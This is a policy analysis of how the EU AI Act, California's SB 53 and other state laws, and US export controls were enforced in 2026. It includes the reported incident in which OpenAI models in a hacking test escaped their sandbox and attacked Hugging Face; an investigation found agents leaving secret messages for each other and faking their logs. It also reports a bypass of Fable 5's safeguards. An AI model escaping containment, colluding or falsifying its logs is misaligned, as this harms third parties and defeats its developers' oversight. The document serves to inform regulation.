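In May the Commission decides to evaluate the model. Its decision sets a deadline for access to the weights and any internal version without the usual refusals, over a fast connection and without logging. Its experts run the virus test and find that the model can guide a beginner through several of the hard steps. The Commission could now order interim measures and suspend the model in Europe while it investigates.

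In June the company offers to block the dangerous answers, run the test on every future model and let outsiders check the results. If the Commission accepts, the commitments become binding and the matter can end without a fine. If the company later breaks them, the Commission can reopen any proceedings it has closed.

Suppose the offer is weak, and in September the Commission opens proceedings and later sends its preliminary findings. The company gets at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages, excluding annexes of evidence. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can generally read the Commission's file without redactions, but they may not pass on what they learn. The company's own staff get redacted copies of the documents that the findings rely on. These restrictions protect rivals and informants, although the company may still be able to identify a whistleblower if only three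 colleagues could have known the information.

The Commission can then fine the company up to €600 million, which is 3% of €20 billion. The company can take the decision to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel the fine, reduce it or increase it.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the breach or, if the breach is continuing, from the day it ends. Each formal step, such as a request for documents or an invitation to a dialogue, restarts the five years, up to a total of ten years. Time during which a court hears a challenge does not count. Once the fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it. The company's reply has a page limit and a deadline, but the implementing regulation sets no deadline for the Commission to finish.

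### What the Commission has done since August

Accounts differ on when the Commission first used its powers. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests for information to 24 August 2026. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, so this is probably the date on the letters. That date also fits Euractiv's interview of 26 August, in which Henna Virkkunen said the requests had gone out that week. 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, gives 29 August, and TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) gives 1 September, but these seem to be days on which the Commission discussed the requests publicly.

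According to Euractiv, the Commission asked more than thirty companies about copyright, mainly those that had published no summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. It sent safety questions to an unnamed group of developers with the most advanced models, leaving out some with whom the Office was already in close contact. It asked how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Some other reports give the impression that more than thirty companies had to answer questions about catastrophic risk.

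On 11 September, after the summer's break-ins, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was time for companies to get their advanced models under control, and that the Commission could recall a model if necessary. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

In October Virkkunen told a summit in Dublin that the Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. These requests may be the August letters, since the topics she listed are nearly the same, or they may be later ones. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Office had found the documents the two companies volunteered about the incidents insufficient. In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk,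 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or slip to January (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). Two days later, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

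The AI Office has also opened three channels for outsiders to report problems, according to the Chinese business news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (第一财经, 2026). Anyone can complain about a suspected breach. A business that builds on someone else's model can complain that the provider hasn't met its duties on documentation, copyright or security, and the Commission must offer to hear that business before dropping a case its complaint started. People who work with AI providers can report wrongdoing confidentially through a whistleblower tool. The Commission can also interview a company's staff during an investigation, according to McNeil.

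### Does the Act reach a model that escapes during testing?

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, but most of the AI Act's duties concern models on the market. Lawyers therefore disagree about whether the Act applies, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt.

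The case against the Commission, as 虎嗅网 sets it out, rests on the Act's definitions. The definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. A "provider" is a company that places a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. If a company runs even its most dangerous model only internally and never releases it, then arguably there is no regulated model and no provider, and the duties to evaluate the model, secure it and report incidents never begin.

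The Commission can reasonably reply that Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to reduce risks that may stem from the "development" of those models as well as from their sale and use. That word would have very little effect if everything before release were exempt. Providers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold, which can happen in the middle of training.

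Whether OpenAI can claim the exemption for unreleased models may depend on which model did what in the Hugging Face break-in. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that one of the two models involved was Sol, OpenAI's flagship. The exemption would be hard to claim if Sol was on sale in Europe at the time, but OpenAI would have a much better argument if it was testing a version it had never released. Cornelißen reports that the Commission declined to say which versions were available in the EU.

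Even if the Commission wins this argument, its most powerful order, taking a model off the European market, wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because no customer was involved. The company could go on testing the same model in California, and a model that gets onto the internet there can attack a server in Paris. An order to improve the company's containment, backed by a fine for refusing, would be more useful. But it would raise the same legal question of whether the Commission can make such an order about a laboratory outside the EU and a model that isn't for sale.

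### The complaint that the office is too weak

Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company's blog post, and wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Axel Voss, a German member of the Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. He also blamed the Commission's working methods, which he thinks don't suit such a fast-moving technology (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

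Staffing is the obvious weakness. Stan put the unit that evaluates frontier models at 36 people just before the powers took effect. Three days later, McNeil reported that the AI Office was adding 38. But at the end of September, according to Uuk's summary, the *New York Times* still counted only about 40 people in the AI safety unit. The new recruits may work elsewhere in the Office or may not have arrived by then. Either way, a few dozen people are checking the work of companies that employ thousands. Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain, a think tank, that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The EU's 2026 amendments to the Act also added to the Office's work, which now includes supervising some AI products that a company builds on its own model.

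In November, Pour Demain, The Future Society and CeSIA sent EU leaders an open letter, which Uuk also summarises. They want the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers say about themselves. A company reports how much computation it used and how its model did in tests, and the Office has little means of checking. Article 92 gives the Commission the legal right to check, but it lacks the people and equipment. Hiring more staff is easier than passing a new law, although the Commission has to compete with some of the best-paying employers in the world.

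In the Office's defence, it sent its first requests within about three weeks of getting its powers, even though this was in August, when much of Brussels is on holiday. Mätzler notes that it has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. Asking questions first also makes some sense, because if the Commission fined OpenAI on a disputed reading of the Act and lost in court, every other developer would learn that its laboratory was beyond the Commission's reach.

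### The complaint that the rules are vague or heavy

Meta is the best-known company to have refused the Code of Practice. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. His complaint about uncertainty has some merit, since the dispute over testing shows that a company trying to obey the law can't be sure which of its models the law covers. But that uncertainty comes from the Act itself, and refusing the code leaves Meta with less guidance on how to comply. If Kaplan is right that the code demands more than the Act, a company can still use its own method of complying and defend it.

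Mätzler, whose firm works for providers, remarks that the first "simple" request wasn't as simple as its title suggested. Companies were expected to have already worked out whether the Act covered their models and to have their documents ready. That is a small burden for OpenAI or Google. It would be a larger one for a company of twenty people that has trained a modest general-purpose model, although that company would not face the questions on systemic risk. TIC's en la Web, a Spanish blog for small businesses, says the requests go to companies that develop models or put them on the market, not to firms that only use them.

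The Trump administration objects to international AI regulation because it thinks rules slow innovation, and large EU fines on American technology companies have annoyed the president. Virkkunen replied at a conference in the autumn that good regulation builds the trust that innovation depends on. That may be true for hospitals or banks that hesitate to buy AI, but it is less convincing for frontier developers, which have had no trouble finding users without such regulation. A better answer is that the Act delays them little, since no official has to approve a model before its release. According to Uuk's summary of the *New York Times* report, the Commission's leaders were still undecided in September about whether to tighten regulation, given the possible economic cost if other countries didn't follow.

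### A precedent from social media

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, is the closest guide to how the EU will enforce the AI Act. The Commission enforces it directly against the largest platforms, as it enforces the AI Act against model providers. This avoids the problem with the EU's privacy law, which depends on 27 sets of national authorities, some of which lack money and staff.

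The platform law began to apply to the largest companies in August 2023. By December the Commission had opened a case against X, formerly Twitter, over content moderation, transparency and deceptive design. Cases against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta followed. Christoph reports that none of these cases led to a fine in the first year, but argues that they still had an effect, because platforms that might have treated the law as a formality saw the Commission using it. If the AI Office opens its first cases this winter, it will have moved at about the same speed with a smaller and less experienced team. The platform law's maximum fine is twice as high, at 6% of turnover.

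The AI Act now overlaps with the Digital Services Act. The Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, so OpenAI has to assess the risks that the service poses to elections, children and fundamental rights. Lena-Maria Böswald of interface, a European think tank, thinks this law is better than the AI Act for addressing harms that come from how people use ChatGPT. But it can't replace the AI Act because, as Uuk's summary of Böswald's analysis explains, it doesn't govern how a company trains a model. Böswald recommends that the teams enforcing the two laws combine their risk assessments.

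The Commission issued its first fine in the X case, €120 million, in December 2025, two years after opening the case. At that pace, a case against OpenAI or Anthropic would finish around the end of 2028, when the models that escaped last summer will probably be several generations out of date. Binding commitments could come much sooner and could also cover the company's later models.

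## What can American states enforce?

California's Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation of the state's frontier AI law. The law doesn't give anyone the power to test a model or take it off the market, powers the European Commission has. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in January 2027, so only California's has been tested by a real incident so far, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. A state official said the break-in fell below the law's reporting threshold.

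Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025. In July, State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, had announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that it would build on the "trust, but verify" approach of an expert group Newsom had convened. Companies design and publish their own safety practices, and the state checks their claims.

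### Which companies does SB 53 cover?

SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, or has started training one that it intends to take past that threshold. The $500 million revenue test for "large" developers includes affiliates' revenues. A frontier developer below that level needs no safety framework, but it must publish some basic facts about a new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

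The penalties section of SB 53, in the enacted text as AGORA reproduces it, applies only to large developers, which leaves an odd gap. A laboratory could raise billions from investors and train an enormous model before it has anything to sell. It would have to report a serious incident within 15 days, but SB 53 sets no penalty if it doesn't. The legislators sensibly wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, but a company with no revenue isn't necessarily behind it. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change definitions such as that of a large developer.

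### What must a large developer do?

Most of SB 53 depends on the term "catastrophic risk". It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model also has to do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
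- carry out a cyberattack, or a crime such as theft or murder, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage.

In its safety framework, the developer must explain how it decides whether a model could pose such a risk, and how it reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively internally. It must review the whole framework at least once a year. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

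When a developer releases a new model, or substantially changes an old one, it must publish a transparency report. The basic version gives little more than the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and explain how far outside evaluators took part. It may remove trade secrets and anything whose publication would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

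SB 53 requires a large developer to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule, and they are exempt from California's public records law. The word "any" is a weakness. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that if a company has to report only the assessments it carries out, and no rule sets a minimum for them, it has a reason to skip them or do them badly. SB 53 limits this problem a little by requiring the developer to explain in its framework how it assesses internal use, and to follow that framework.

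Any frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The report to the Office need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description, and whether the incident involved internal use. The public can't request these reports either. From January 2027 the Office will send the legislature and the governor a yearly summary that doesn't identify the companies.

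Finally, SB 53's ban on false statements covers more than compliance with the framework. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, or about how it manages that risk, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time. The ban isn't limited to the documents that SB 53 requires, so a reassuring blog post could be used as evidence against the company that published it.

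### What does a breach cost?

A large developer faces a penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report an incident or does not follow its own framework. Under the enacted text, the penalty depends on how serious the violation is, up to $1 million per violation. Some summaries give a higher maximum, which comes from an earlier draft. Customers and injured people cannot sue for the penalty.

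If the developer that skipped its virus test had promised the test in its framework, skipping it is one violation and describing it as complete is another. The Attorney General could perhaps add the defective transparency report as a third. The maximum penalty for all three would be $3 million, while the same conduct could cost the company €600 million in the EU. A judge might count the violations differently, because the statute doesn't define what counts as one violation.

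The Attorney General would also have to find out that the test never happened, perhaps by subpoenaing documents under other laws.

### How do New York and Illinois differ?

New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. She announced a shorter deadline for incident reports, higher penalties for repeat offenders, and a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

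Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Act's yearly independent audit as a significant step beyond the other two laws. The law firm Latham & Watkins reports penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The deadline in the table comes from *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*, which da Costa wrote before the governor signed the bill.

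| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coverage** | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | The same two thresholds | The same training threshold; the main duties fall on large developers |
| **Main duties** | Safety framework, transparency reports, summaries of internal risk, incident reports | Similar, with a more detailed framework and a disclosure statement filed with the state | Similar, with a disclosure statement and a yearly independent audit |
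| **Deadline for incident reports** | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Who can seek penalties** | Attorney General only | Attorney General | Attorney General only |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| **Start** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 |

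Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws similar enough to amount to a national standard in practice, since developers release their models nationwide. More states may pass similar laws, unless Congress overrides state laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts that also centre on published safety frameworks.

A 72-hour deadline is an improvement on 15 days, but only for events that qualify as critical safety incidents. Arnold and Llerena point out that all three states define that term identically, so if the Hugging Face break-in falls outside California's law, it would fall outside the other two.

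### Why didn't OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face break-in?

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives OpenAI's account of the test that led to the break-in. To measure accurately how well its models could hack, the company had switched off the filters that normally stop them. The models apparently attacked Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to leave the test environment or attack another company.

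Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. Five days later OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible.

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

| What the definition requires | Does the break-in fit? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them without permission, and this causes death or injury | No. The models were looking for test answers, and nobody was hurt. |
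| A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm | Apparently not. An unsupervised cyberattack and an escape from control are both on the statute's list, but the damage was far below $1 billion. |
| A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury | No. OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt. |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

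Only the deception clause can apply before anyone has suffered serious harm. It has several conditions, and an incident must meet all of them.

When Arnold and Llerena examined the clause in July, they weren't sure that the models had deceived OpenAI. A model can use every available means to pass a test without hiding anything, and nobody outside the company knew whether these models had tried to hide anything.

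Commentators also disagreed about whether the law's exception for tests covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. KQED reported that it does. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly, and their reading fits the text better. The statute exempts only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, and OpenAI's was designed to measure hacking.

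They thought the condition about increased catastrophic risk would be the hardest to meet. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities makes a catastrophe slightly more likely, and this incident had injured nobody and done limited financial damage. They concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it.

The state was firmer. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at its Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

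Later that month, METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI risks, published an investigation of the attack. According to Mission Local, they found that about 700 AI agents had joined it, and that agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own logs. Faking logs is fairly plain deception, so that condition now looks much easier to meet. The argument about risk is stronger too, because hundreds of agents cooperating in an unsupervised cyberattack is close to one of the ways the statute says a catastrophe could happen. A judge could still decide that a break-in at one company, which that company stopped, doesn't demonstrate a material increase in catastrophic risk. But the question is more open than Snow's answer suggested, and the Attorney General decides whether to sue.

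A more basic problem with the clause is that a developer has no duty to report until it discovers both that its model was deceptive and that the episode demonstrated a greater risk of catastrophe. The state would want an investigation to establish those things. Until then, the developer decides whether its own incident qualifies.

### Was the law too narrow?

Wiener has defended SB 53 but argued that California should have gone further. In July he told KQED that he still thought the law was strong but that there was more work to do. By September he was telling Mission Local that SB 1047, his stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. He said people had called its supporters "doomers" and added, "It turns out we were right, and the critics were wrong." He was running for Congress at the time, and employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had given money to support him.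 He has a good case against the critics who called such risks science fiction, but it is harder to know whether the vetoed bill would have led to a report. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that in early September he and legislators from New York and Illinois asked the leading companies to agree on an industry-wide safety pact.

Newsom had argued in his veto message that a law focused on only the most expensive, large-scale models could give the public "a false sense of security". This objection is strange because he later signed SB 53, which also applies only above a very high computing threshold. His office's better argument is that SB 53 was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services added that the law was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company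 reportable. That is reasonable, since the state learns nothing about frontier AI from a stolen laptop. But a model escaping its developer's control and attacking a third party is not an ordinary security incident.

The general argument for starting with transparency is that nobody yet knows enough to write detailed rules. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. In their Carnegie report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues accept that waiting for better knowledge could leave people exposed to serious harm, so they value a law that makes companies produce evidence in the meantime.

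The law did badly by that standard in July. Nearly everything the public learned about the break-in came from Hugging Face, from OpenAI's voluntary statements, and from METR and Redwood, which had access only because OpenAI allowed it. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited METR and Redwood's investigation to 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities as early as May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

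So far, California has relied more on trusting companies than on verifying what they say. An earlier version of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement (CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025). Singer and colleagues want California to strengthen outside evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

Arnold and Llerena propose a modest change: developers would have to report a loss of control or the theft of a model even if nobody was hurt, and officials could adjust the definition of an incident as they learned more. A short confidential report would cost a company very little, so there is no good reason to wait for fifty casualties before requiring one. The break-in is therefore a strong argument against SB 53's definition, but not against starting with transparency.

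OpenAI now wants a stronger law too, though it lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company asked for a duty to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That duty would cover conduct like the Hugging Face break-in. It would not cover a model that disabled its own developer's monitoring and attacked nobody else, which may be the more worrying event.

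Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that one expert suspects new rules would also hold back OpenAI's competitors, because large companies can absorb the cost more easily. But if the amendment applies only to companies with revenues above $500 million, it would affect few start-ups.

### What have the states enforced so far?

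There is no public record of a penalty or settlement under SB 53 as of early December 2026.

The first well-known accusation came in February, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but also called the wording "ambiguous", Fortune reported. When a company writes the standard and the text is unclear, the company can explain afterwards what it meant, and the Attorney General has to persuade a judge that it meant something else. In August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing on the break-in, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

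States can also use older laws, and some without a frontier AI law have started to investigate. Fifteen states joined a coalition demanding answers from OpenAI about the break-in (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Alabama went further and issued a subpoena in August (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

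California has taken the strongest action. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August, served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September and sued the company on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about how closely it supervised its tests. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that it was hard to imagine OpenAI expecting its agents to escape, so the court will probably hear a lot about what the company knew in May and June.

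The front page of the complaint cites California's unfair competition law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. A public nuisance is something that interferes with the health, safety or comfort of a whole community, such as a factory that pollutes a river, and a court can order the person responsible to end it. SB 53 expressly leaves such remedies in place. They probably suit Bonta better, because SB 53 allows only a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, while the older laws let a judge order OpenAI to change how it tests its models.

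SB 53 could still matter in the case, because the unfair competition law forbids "unlawful" business practices and a breach of SB 53 could support a claim under it. SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow a framework that covers the risk of models circumventing oversight during internal use, so Bonta could try to prove a breach without showing that the break-in was a reportable incident. If OpenAI's assurances about supervision were false and concerned catastrophic risk, they might also break SB 53's ban on misleading statements.

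Bonta needs OpenAI's internal records to prove any of this. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports Bonta's complaint that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

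## Can the US federal government stop a model?

The federal government has already stopped two models. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter, and by midnight the company had switched off its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer in the world. Commerce did not need a court order, as California does to make OpenAI change how it tests its models. But no statute sets out when the federal government may stop a model. Commerce relied on export controls, and lawyers doubt that these cover someone typing a question into a chatbot.

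### From a voluntary scheme to a shutdown

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Trump administration had promised to stay out of the AI industry's way, but it now wanted to examine such models before release. According to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, the president dropped a plan for a 90-day review after industry leaders argued that it would slow American companies down relative to China.

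On 2 June he signed a milder version, Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber abilities. California and the EU use a computing threshold instead. A developer can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and can help the government choose those partners. This part of the order expressly does not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

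The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that major developers could decline to take part in the scheme, and that the review might be too short to find the risks.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. They share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work. The letter from Commerce arrived that Friday at 5:21 p.m. Under its main demand, Anthropic now needed a licence to supply either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, 2026, reposting a Bloomberg report).

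The ban allowed Americans to keep using both models. But it covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. R Street notes that opening an account takes little more than an email address, and that anyone can disguise their location with cheap software. Anthropic could obey the order only by cutting everyone off. A company that had verified its customers' citizenship could have kept serving Americans, so the worldwide shutdown depended as much on Anthropic's lack of citizenship records as on the government's power.

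The shutdown also hit American allies, some of whom were using Mythos to find weaknesses in their critical systems. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that the timing was awkward, because a week earlier a presidential memorandum had told national security agencies to make sure that no company could disable an AI system the US military depended on. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, drew a similar lesson for his country, saying it was never a good idea to have only one option, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*.

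The Commerce Department lifted its restrictions in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the restrictions on Fable stayed in place and that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable was available again the next day.

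Meanwhile OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6. Two White House offices asked it to start with a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which calls this the first such request to an American company before a launch. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month and expected to stagger the release. It had not expected the government to approve each customer, as Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) explains. The preview went to about 20 companies. OpenAI said publicly that this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default", but it complied because it thought complying was the quickest way to a general release. The general release came on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

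### Did Anthropic's safeguards fail?

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Nobody disputes that the method worked, but people disagree about how much it mattered.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, relays the government's account from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that the technique allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. By his account, Anthropic refused, and the government imposed export controls as a last resort. In July, members of a House committee asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, about reports that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. Kessler defended the letter, saying it was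 based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026).

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. It says the government gave the company only verbal evidence, and that the technique had turned up a few minor software flaws, all already known. It warns that recalling models over findings like this would halt almost every new release in the industry. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the company tried the most serious result on eight other models, some much weaker, and all could reproduce it. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses harmless requests more often. Sacks says Anthropic refused a request to fix or withdraw the model, but neither statement mentions this request.

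Most of the public detail comes from Anthropic, which had a great deal of money at stake. But it named the models it used for comparison, so others can check that part. R Street also cites an outside security researcher who reviewed the findings and thought the government had overreacted.

When the committee pressed Kessler on who had done the evaluation, he said that this work belongs to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of Commerce. According to Anthropic, the Center's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. The two accounts aren't strictly incompatible, because strong safeguards can still have one serious flaw. The Center's evaluation would probably show which account is closer to the truth.

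### How the letter works

The Export Administration Regulations govern what American companies may send abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security runs them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations cover physical goods, software and "technology", which here means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If an item needs a licence, the company must apply for one before exporting it.

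When a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States, the deemed-export rule counts this as an export to that person's home country. An engineer in San Francisco who shows a secret chip design to a Brazilian colleague may have exported it to Brazil. The rule doesn't apply if the colleague is a US permanent resident.

Companies can normally see which items need a licence by reading the published regulations. With an "is informed" letter, the bureau instead tells one company privately that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. They usually concern particular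 customers. Kessler told the House committee that a letter doesn't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications, and that this one had no interagency review.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds in the letter to Anthropic. One is a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the bureau demand a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. The law firm thinks the fear of foreign spies using these models had some basis in fact. But it found no precedent for using that fear to restrict all foreigners, as the letter did, whether or not they had ties to an intelligence service.

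### Do export controls cover an AI model?

The answer depends on what Anthropic is supposed to have exported: the weights, the model's answers or access to the running model.

The weights are the easiest case, because they are the technology itself. The Biden administration put the weights of some models on the export control list, but the Trump administration dropped that rule. Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so, as Rozenshtein points out, a control on them would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign staff, who might include the researchers needed to fix the problem.

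If software for cyberattacks is a controlled item, a model's answer telling a user in another country how to build some is arguably controlled technology. This argument fits the government's concern but not the letter, which named the models without specifying any kind of answer. The letter therefore also stopped people abroad from using Fable for harmless tasks such as planning a holiday. Rozenshtein thinks a ban that broad would be justified only if Anthropic's filters didn't work, so the legal question again depends on the disputed facts.

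The shutdown took away access to the running model, and Commerce's case is weakest on this point. Mayer Brown cites three of the bureau's own opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which using software over the internet is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. The opinions were still on the bureau's website when it wrote to Anthropic. In January the House also passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend export controls to this kind of use, which suggests it did not think Commerce already had the power.

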